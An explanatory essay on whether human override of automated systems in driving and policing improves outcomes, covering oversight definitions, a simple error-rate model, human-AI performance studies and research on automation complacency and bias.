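# Human override of automated systems in driving and policing: does it help or harm?

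## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, what an automated system does in each case. Carmakers rely on one when they sell cars that steer themselves while a driver keeps watch. Police forces rely on one when software picks out a face or scores a suspect and an officer decides what to do next. An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's output or action with another. Machines make mistakes, which is the usual argument for allowing overrides. People also make mistakes, including overruling a machine that was right, so it is an open question whether the person makes the results better or worse.

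A driver is on a motorway in a car that holds its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead. She has had nothing to do for forty minutes when the car fails to detect a lorry standing across the lane. She has a second or two to notice that the car isn't slowing down and to brake.

In retrospective facial recognition, a detective might run a still from a shop's camera against a database of custody photographs. The software returns a list of similar faces, closest first. He can investigate the man at the top, look further down, or conclude that the person in the still isn't on the list. He has time to decide, but he can't tell from the screen whether he is right.

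Part of the trouble with the phrase "human in the loop" is that it covers both of these people. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider the usual definition so vague as to be practically meaningless, and they trace some of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". A friend keeps you in the loop by telling you what is happening, without expecting you to do anything. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back. A person can easily have all the information but no control, or have control but too little information to use it.

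### Where the person stands

Writers on automation usually distinguish three positions. Somebody "in the loop", in the strict sense, approves each decision before it takes effect, as the detective does. Somebody "on the loop" monitors a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, as the driver does. Somebody "in command" sets the rules and reviews the results afterwards, but doesn't intervene in individual cases. Those rules might cover which roads the car may use, or whose faces go on a watchlist and how close a resemblance must be to trigger an alert. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes drawbacks of the first two positions. Approval at every step is slow, and the person may not know enough to contribute at each one. Monitoring removes the need for constant approval, but only works if the person keeps track of both the machine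 and its surroundings.

The strict sense of "human in the loop" is narrower than most people's use of the phrase. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, counts anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, including a driver who monitors an automated system. The person does not have to be good at intervening. This is an advantage, because a definition that counted only "meaningful" involvement would settle in advance whether human involvement helps.

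They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A lift that travels to the fourth floor on request has no human in its loop, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in it. Similarly, when police use software to compare two faces, no officer is in the loop for the comparison itself, but one is if the task includes deciding whom to stop.

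A more practical way to tell the positions apart, which Wilson and colleagues also raise, is to ask whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction. The car drives into the lorry unless the driver intervenes, whereas nothing happens to the man on the detective's screen, at least on paper, until the detective acts.

In 2014, the engineering standards body SAE International launched a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Only the middle levels matter for human override.

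At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still counts this as the human driving, and its *Levels of Automation* summarizes the level as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system drives without anyone watching it, but the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 (driverless operation), the system drives within set limits, such as a defined service area, and needs no human to take over.

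The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the complete driving task to the system from Level 3 upward, so a person in the driver's seat is not driving. At lower levels, the driver "must constantly supervise", in the wording reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout.

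The levels describe what the machine can do, not who is actually involved. Crootof and colleagues note that even a Level 5 car could have a human in the loop if the law gave its occupant a reason to use the controls. A Level 4 car on trial may carry a safety driver, a trained employee who supervises it and can intervene. A Level 4 taxi with an empty front seat may still get advice from staff in an office (remote assistance).

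### A veto, a choice, a takeover

People in the same position can have very different powers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify them using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is a person, and the classification depends on how many of the person's answers can change the output.

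- If none can, and the person may only stop the program, the arrangement is "trivial monitoring". The output is a fixed function of the input, and the human can suppress it but can't alter it.
- If exactly one can, and the person's answer to it becomes the final output, it is an "endpoint action".
- If more than one can, with no limit set beforehand, it is an "involved interaction".

Their example is a route planner. It might offer a single route to accept or reject, or a choice of routes, such as the fastest or the most fuel-efficient. Or it might ask when you are leaving and who is coming with you, and then suggest taking the train.

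Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer to possible matches. The officer has something close to a bare veto, since she can act on an alert or dismiss it. She can weed out false alerts, where the passer-by is not the person on the watchlist, but she can't use her veto to find a wanted man the system missed. The detective has a free choice among outputs, so he can also pick the wrong face from a list that contains the right one.

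The driver's case fits the scheme badly because the oracle in the formal model replies instantly. A driver has to notice the problem, think of a better action and carry it out, in a car that travels about thirty metres every second at 110 km/h. A takeover can therefore fail even when the decision was correct, and it can cause a new accident, for example if the driver swerves into the next lane. Vetoes and choices from a list don't carry that risk.

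Any of these powers can turn out to have no effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a reviewer's decision that nobody in the workplace acts on.

### Two ways for the check to fail

Even when a person has real power to override the system, the check can still fail because a machine error goes uncorrected. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, recounts a 2016 case in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. No one corrected the error in time, and the crash was fatal.

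The check can also fail because the person overrules an output that was correct. This is a harmful override, as opposed to a correct override, in which the machine was wrong and the human's choice is right. A driver who grabs the wheel from a car that was already steering safely around a cyclist, and hits the kerb, has made one. So has an officer who waves through a man whom the camera identified accurately. (An override can also swap one wrong answer for another, as when the detective rejects an innocent man at the top of the list in favour of an innocent man further down. The number of errors stays the same, though somebody else now suffers for it.)

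Sterz and colleagues link the two failures to opposite attitudes. People who rely too heavily on a system miss its errors, while people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, reject its good results. Automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine because it usually works, is one cause of missed errors. Instructions alone can't prevent both failures, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious across the board will probably catch more of the machine's mistakes but also overturn more of its correct answers. Which effect is larger depends on how often the machine is wrong.

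Missed errors are also easier to notice than harmful overrides. A missed error can lead to a crash or a wrongful arrest, which is then investigated. A harmful override usually leaves no trace, because when an officer dismisses a camera's correct match, the wanted man walks away and nobody learns that the match was right. A count of the errors that human reviewers caught is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are useful, unless someone has also counted the correct outputs they rejected.

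### How driving and policing differ

Driving and policing differ most obviously in how much time the human has. Crootof and colleagues regard a split-second emergency as the most dangerous moment for a human to take control of an automated vehicle, because the handover takes time and invites errors. They cite a finding by US regulators, reported in 2022, that in sixteen crashes Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A detective can spend days on a face match. Some police decisions are rushed, though, and some driving decisions are not. An officer beside a live camera has to act before the passer-by is out of reach, while remote staff who advise a stopped car may have longer than that. The time needed also varies within a single job. EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge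 whether it shows an offence.

Drivers and police officers also get different feedback on their decisions. A driver who misses a serious error by the car often finds out immediately, in a crash. But when she does step in, she doesn't learn whether the car would have coped without her. An officer may hear weeks later that a suspect had a solid alibi, or may never hear anything. If he dismissed a correct match, he has no reason to expect to hear about it. Missing or late feedback makes it hard to improve at either task, even with long experience.

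The underlying problem is that the truth can be hard to establish. A collision is a physical fact, and engineers can try to reconstruct what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. A facial recognition match is also either right or wrong, though perhaps nobody can establish which. Risk scores are harder to check. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. If an officer detains somebody because of a high score, that person has little opportunity to reoffend, so the decision removes the evidence that would have tested the prediction.

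The driver and the officer also differ in who gets hurt when they make a mistake. The driver's own safety depends on her attention, as does that of her passengers and everyone else on the road, so one might expect her to stay alert. The officer risks much less, since a false match harms the person he stops and a wrongly dismissed one harms a future victim. Some of the harm in policing also happens before any human check can prevent it. EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. The police may release a suspect after a human assessment, but by then he has already been arrested.

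### Human alone, machine alone, and the two together

To find out whether an override helps, one must measure how well the human alone, the machine alone, and the two together perform the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "augmentation" for cases where the pair beats the human alone, and "synergy" for cases where it beats both the human alone and the machine alone.

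They illustrate the gap with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone, so harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones by about four in every hundred reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%, so correct overrides outnumbered harmful ones by about seventeen in every hundred pictures.

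The hotel review result is closer to the average. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Human–AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better partner. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, with only small human audits.

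These averages don't apply directly to driving and policing. The update leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, including the kind of tools police have used to score suspects. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input, which is roughly the detective's situation but not the driver's. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Still, two reviews with almost no studies in common give good reason not to assume that a human plus a machine is better than either alone.

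The figure for the machine alone is most often missing. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 update included it, and those came from controlled experiments. It is harder to get on public roads, because no responsible person would test a Level 2 car without a driver. The figure also matters because human oversight should not be used to prop up a bad system, according to EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). EDPS counts overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as forms of oversight, and holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not be in use until it is fixed.

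A supervisor who is less accurate than her machine can improve on her own unaided results by following its advice every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, ethical and legal considerations aside, she should then be there at all. On accuracy alone, she is worth keeping only if she chooses her overrides well enough for the pair to beat the machine. Often, though, the ethical and legal considerations are the whole reason for having her there. A society may want a human being to answer for an arrest, or think that the suspect is owed that, and Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might serve, of which correcting errors is only one. But even a person whom the law puts there for the sake of dignity or accountability will overrule some outputs and let others stand, and each of those decisions will be right or wrong.

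## When does the option to override improve the result?

The option to override improves on the machine alone if the human corrects more errors than she introduces. Whether she does depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the machine's error rate
- *h*, the share of the machine's errors that the human corrects
- *f*, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the human wrongly overrules

Two kinds of error remain after her review. Machine errors that she let through make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all cases. Errors that she introduced by overruling a correct output make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The joint error rate is the sum:

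*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The machine alone would have been wrong in a share *e* of cases, so the human helps only if

*e* · *h* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side is the rate of correct overrides and the right side is the rate of harmful ones.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (*h* = 0.5) and wrongly overrules one correct output in twenty (*f* = 0.05). Her effect on 1,000 cases depends heavily on how good the machine is:

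| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

When the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the person overseeing it reduces errors only slightly. When it is wrong in 1% of cases, she increases the number of errors more than fivefold, even though she is just as careful, because she has few errors to correct and many correct outputs to spoil. With these values of *h* and *f*, she breaks even when the machine is wrong in one case out of eleven.

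Equivalently, *h*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the machine is wrong once in a hundred cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one; if it is wrong once in a thousand, more than 999 times as likely. At the 1% error rate, even a reviewer who catches every error does harm if she also rejects more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

In practice, *h* and *f* probably change as the machine improves. Someone who rarely sees an error may look less carefully for the next one and overrule the machine less often. The table leaves this out to isolate the effect of the error rate.

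The relevant error rate is the one among the cases the human sees. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces and raises twenty alerts, eight of them false. Very few passers-by trigger a false alert, but for the officer who checks the alerts, *e* is 40%. She helps if she is more than 1.5 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one, which is much easier than reviewing all 100,000 faces. Sending a person only the cases the machine is uncertain about uses the same effect.

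### Catching more errors can still make things worse

When there are only two possible answers, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be correct. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call a version of this "Human Correction" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. They assume that the machine is more accurate than the human and that any answer the two agree on becomes the final decision. They prove that, under these assumptions, the pair outperforms both the human and the machine alone if and only if Human Correction holds.

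The analysis also covered seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real one. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists ended up with the right answer 66% of the time, and the endoscopists only 42% of the time. Yet the radiologists made errors in 23% of cases, compared with 20% for their AI alone, while the endoscopists cut the error rate from 27% to 20%. This was because the radiologists rejected 20% of the AI's correct answers and the endoscopists only 5.5%, so counting only the errors caught would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

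Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and most overrides were harmful. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. The knee MRI data don't fit this explanation well. When radiologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about nine times out of ten. Their problem was that they also stuck to their wrong answers. A more accurate machine is also harder to improve on even if nobody's behaviour changes, as the table above illustrates.

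### When one kind of mistake is worse

Counting errors treats all of them as equally bad, which they seldom are. To allow for this, multiply each side of the condition by what the mistake costs. The human then helps if

*e* · *h* × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *e*) · *f* × (cost of a harmful override)

Take the last row of the table, and let each case be a moment at which a car decides to drive on. In 1% of these moments it should have braked for a pedestrian. Over 1,000 such moments, the driver prevents five collisions and brakes needlessly 49.5 times. On a plain count of errors, she makes the car much worse. But she is worth having if hitting a pedestrian is more than 9.9 times as bad as braking for nothing, and almost everybody would say that it is. (The comparison is closer in fast, dense traffic, where needless braking can cause a collision from behind.)

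In the policing example, whether the override helps depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the middle row of the table describes 1,000 camera alerts, 100 of them false, the officer spares 50 innocent people a stop and lets 45 wanted people walk away. If both mistakes are equally bad, she is slightly better than no check at all. A police chief who thinks losing a suspect is twice as bad as stopping an innocent person will conclude that she makes the system worse, while a civil liberties lawyer with the opposite weights will conclude that she makes it much better, even if they agree on every fact. The weights may also change from one alert to the next, since losing a man wanted for murder is worse than losing one who hasn't paid a fine.

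Vaccaro and colleagues, whose average results count against human involvement, argue that it may still be desirable in radiology and bail decisions to include a person alongside a more accurate AI if the person reduces the number of rare but very serious errors. When the stakes are high, a smaller share of overrides has to be correct for the option to override to improve the result, but high stakes don't help anyone recognise a dangerous case.

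### Two judges who make the same mistakes

A human can correct the machine only where her own judgment would have been better. Suppose she and the machine would each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, she would be right in about 90 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong. But if they look at the same photographs and both fail on the blurred ones, they might share 80 errors. She could then correct at most 20 of the machine's errors, even if she always knew when to override it.

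She would also be wrong in some cases that the machine gets right, about 90 if their errors are unrelated and 20 if they share 80 errors. Either way, each of them is right in half of their disagreements, so she gains nothing by always following her own opinion. To do better, she needs some further clue about which of them is right, such as a well-founded sense of how sure she is.

Seeing the system's answer can also lead a human reviewer to make similar errors, which makes her review less valuable as a second opinion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments.

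Private information has the opposite effect. A driver may hear a siren that the car can't detect because it has no microphone. A detective may know that the man at the top of the list was in prison on the day of the theft. Facts like these expose particular machine errors without giving people a reason to reject correct outputs, so they raise *h* but not *f*. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites research concluding that giving store managers discretion may raise profits, because the managers have information that the software lacks.

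### Who is better alone?

In a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human alone was better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

The review contrasts two tasks, classifying bird pictures and detecting fake hotel reviews. The tasks are unusually easy to compare because the interface and pool of participants were the same, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. To improve on the AI in either task, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. They did so with birds, where they were more accurate than the AI on their own, but not with hotel reviews. Alone, they classified only 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, barely above the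 50% expected from guessing, so their disagreements with the AI were very weak evidence that it was wrong.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the review, suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust it. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not measure that ability separately, but it fits the bird and review results well. It also points to a problem for oversight, since organisations tend to install a machine because it outperforms their staff, which is when people were worst at correcting it.

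The experiments in the review end in June 2023, so they provide little evidence about newer systems. The losses showed some sign of fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 update on generative AI does not support the idea that the losses are fading. It found a loss of 0.35, which shrank to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight outlying experiments out of 54. Because the update covers a different kind of AI, it replicates the general pattern more than the original result.

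Both averages may understate how well people perform when they do the same job for years. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for research that includes and tests human learning, arguing that people who can't learn can't adapt how they work with an AI. That objection applies better to people who get prompt feedback than to an officer who never finds out whether the match he dismissed was right.

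### The same facts as the machine

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested reviewers who had no private information. Its 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were within two percentile points of the model's. 108 participants had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them.

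Adjustments made the predictions worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. The difference is small, but the participants were trying to improve the predictions. They earned more money for accurate ones, and they changed 63% of the estimates.

More worryingly, participants changed 64% of the better estimates but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points. They also made smaller changes to the worst estimates when they did adjust them. This is probably because participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. The model's estimate is badly wrong when a student does far better or worse than her profile suggests, and someone who sees only the profile can't tell that she did. Yet participants who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't (48 against 41 on a 100-point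 scale).

The participants were not experts, were judging pupils in a foreign school system, and got no feedback on their performance during the experiment. Professionals might do better, but even with experience they would not know a fact that is missing from the file.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information than the machine's score. Their hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year reporting children who may be in danger, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the county can't investigate them all. A needless investigation burdens a family, and a missed danger can end in a child's death.

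In August 2016 the county began showing its call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records. The software also flagged the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong inputs, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high.

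Nobody could ethically have planned such an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it to see whether the screeners had followed the wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of the cases the software had flagged by mistake.

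They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. The results supported their decisions, as social workers opened a child-welfare case after more than half of the investigations where the true score was higher and after 15% of the others.

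De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this to the information the screeners had. They heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. They had also learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always worked with the score may not do as well, but the study couldn't test that.

The study also doesn't show that the overrides helped on balance. A "wrong" score here is one that the software miscalculated, not necessarily a wrong prediction about a child. Screeners rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, which is a rough measure of *h*. They also rejected up to a third of the flags that the software had calculated properly. Some of those rejections were probably harmful, but others may have been wise because the caller had told the screener something that wasn't in any database. We can't work out *f* without knowing how many there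 were of each.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) acknowledges the Allegheny result but treats it as an exception. It argues that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and cites other evidence that algorithmic errors worsen experts' judgments. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a later field experiment in child protection that gives more reason for optimism. The experiment randomly varied whether workers could see an algorithm's risk score, so it could compare what later happened to children whom workers had decided not to investigate, a question the Allegheny data could not settle. Children fared better when workers had the score, even though the workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They shifted their investigations towards children who were at higher risk for reasons the score did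 not capture.

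## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

People stop checking a reliable machine mostly because checking it so rarely changes anything. The driver on the motorway has glanced at the lane markings hundreds of times and found the car between them every time. At least four things then make her worse at checking the machine: her vigilance falls as the minutes pass, her attention moves to other tasks, she starts to give the machine's output too much weight, and she loses the skill and situational awareness she would need to take over.

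Researchers have two terms for most of this. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works, as when a driver stops watching the road. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, as when a detective accepts the top face on the list despite an obvious difference in the ears. The terms overlap in the literature, and some psychologists count missed failures as automation bias too.

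### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with tasks it also makes them unfit to do. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the system and takes over when it fails.

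Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a screen, a once-experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Taking over is also harder because something has usually gone wrong by then. If the readings swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsy corrections are the cause.

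An operator who takes over from an automatic system also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, so any quick decision is based on very little information.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. The call screeners in Allegheny County who rejected many faulty risk scores had the same advantage, because they had learned the job before the score existed.

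A computer often gets a job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

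This argument is stronger for some machines than for others. A police officer can't redo the calculation behind a risk score in her head. But a driver who is watching the road can see a stationary lorry without knowing how the car's software works, and her difficulty is to keep watching.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more contacts the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer on a plain clock face move one small step every second, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps. It did this twelve times in each half hour of a two-hour session. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first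 half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate changed little after that.

People in Mackworth's clock test still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. Bainbridge therefore puts it too strongly when citing Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But a supervisor who misses one failure in four is a poor safeguard, and failures may be much rarer on the road than signals were in the test. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every two or three minutes, while the driver of a good automated car may wait weeks for a failure.

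People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when only one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

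One explanation is that people learn how long to look before they give up. If "nothing there" is the right answer 99 times in 100, a quick "no" is nearly always correct, and searchers begin to give up before they reach the target. They also seem to want stronger evidence before they say "yes". Some of the misses in these experiments may be due to haste, since Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely went away when people could take back their last answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, it persisted for some targets even then. People comparing photographs of faces have similar problems when mismatches are rare.

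A person checking a machine is looking for a rare target, the machine's errors. As the machine improves, its errors become rarer and a quick approval is more often right.

### Attention goes to the other work

A supervisor usually has other things to do, and the next experiment suggests that this matters more than boredom. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally failed to handle a fault, which the participant was supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

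After about twenty minutes, people with the constant system caught roughly one in three of its failures, compared with four in five in the group whose system varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system.

People could watch gauges for that long when it was their only task. When they had other work and the automation seemed to be coping, they moved their attention to where it appeared more useful. They kept returning their attention to a system that sometimes got noticeably worse. Mackworth's result doesn't quite fit this pattern, because his volunteers also had only one task and did get worse. This is probably because an engine fault on a gauge is easier to spot than a double jump of a pointer, which is over in a moment, but the two set-ups differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

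The experiment found a contrast between steady and fluctuating reliability. That is slightly different from a contrast between good and bad machines, though the experiment is often described as proof that reliable machines make people complacent.

### Following advice that the gauges contradict

A person may also pay attention only to the machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that tested for both kinds of failure. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when an aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

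There were 100 events. In six of them the aid gave no prompt, and in another six it gave a wrong one.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 with no prompt from the aid | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

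Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong prompts. Students who had it followed 65% of these, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong, and only one student followed none of them.

People tend to quote the first two rows and leave out the last. Students with the aid did better overall because it helped them on 88 events and misled or failed them on only 12. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events and lost about 6 on the other 12. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it misled or failed them on more than about one event in five.

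The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time on each measure, but they still didn't check it. They also didn't put the saved effort into steering, since their tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the work just as hard. This makes the result hard to explain as a sensible shift of attention to another task.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka explained that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They may also treat the computer as a teammate and make less effort, as people do in groups, or defer to it as an authority. The same article describes a simulator test with airline-style displays in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the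 pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A further experiment supports treating missed failures and wrongly followed advice as separate problems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong prompts but did not miss fewer events. Working in pairs reduced neither error. It is much easier to decide to check a prompt when it appears than to notice an event the system hasn't flagged.

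### Better machines, worse supervisors

If people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, improving a machine makes its supervisor worse at catching them. As a rough illustration based on the baggage-search figures, a reviewer might miss 16% of a machine's errors when it is wrong in 10% of cases, and 30% when it is wrong in 1%. Out of 1,000 cases, she would let through 16 of the worse machine's 100 errors and three of the better machine's ten. The results are still better with the improved machine, and she probably overrules fewer correct outputs too.

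That may not hold if she stops checking altogether. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and she decides she no longer needs to check it. All 20 of its errors now get through, more than the 16 that got past her when the machine made five times as many. The risky period is probably this middle one, when people trust a machine enough to stop checking it but it still makes too many errors to be left unchecked.

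A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera supports the result of the experiment on steady and fluctuating automation. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

How much of the job the machine does also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, from machines that only gather information to machines that also interpret it, choose an action, and carry it out. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. These harms were greatest when the machine went from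 supplying information to choosing the action. For the detective, this is roughly the difference between software that points out similar features in two photographs and software that names a suspect.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the most spending on operator training. Where a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic rather than left to a person. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

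### Is "complacency" just a name for missing something?

Some researchers distrust the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* that such terms replace one label with another. For example, an investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, when the evidence for his complacency is that he missed the warning. This explanation fits any accident, so no accident can count against it, and it tends to put the blame on the last person who could have acted.

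Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, made the more precise objection that missing a failure doesn't show that a supervisor was complacent. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a sensible supervisor looks often at things that change quickly or fail often, and seldom at things that don't. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss some failures that happen while she is looking elsewhere. To show that she was complacent, you would have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

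In Skitka's experiment, a gauge in the red went back to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. Over roughly 67 minutes of flying, the aid failed to announce six events, or about one every eleven minutes. To be sure of catching an unannounced event on a gauge, a student had to look every ten seconds, or more than sixty times for each one. It isn't obvious that a student who was also using a joystick should have checked that often.

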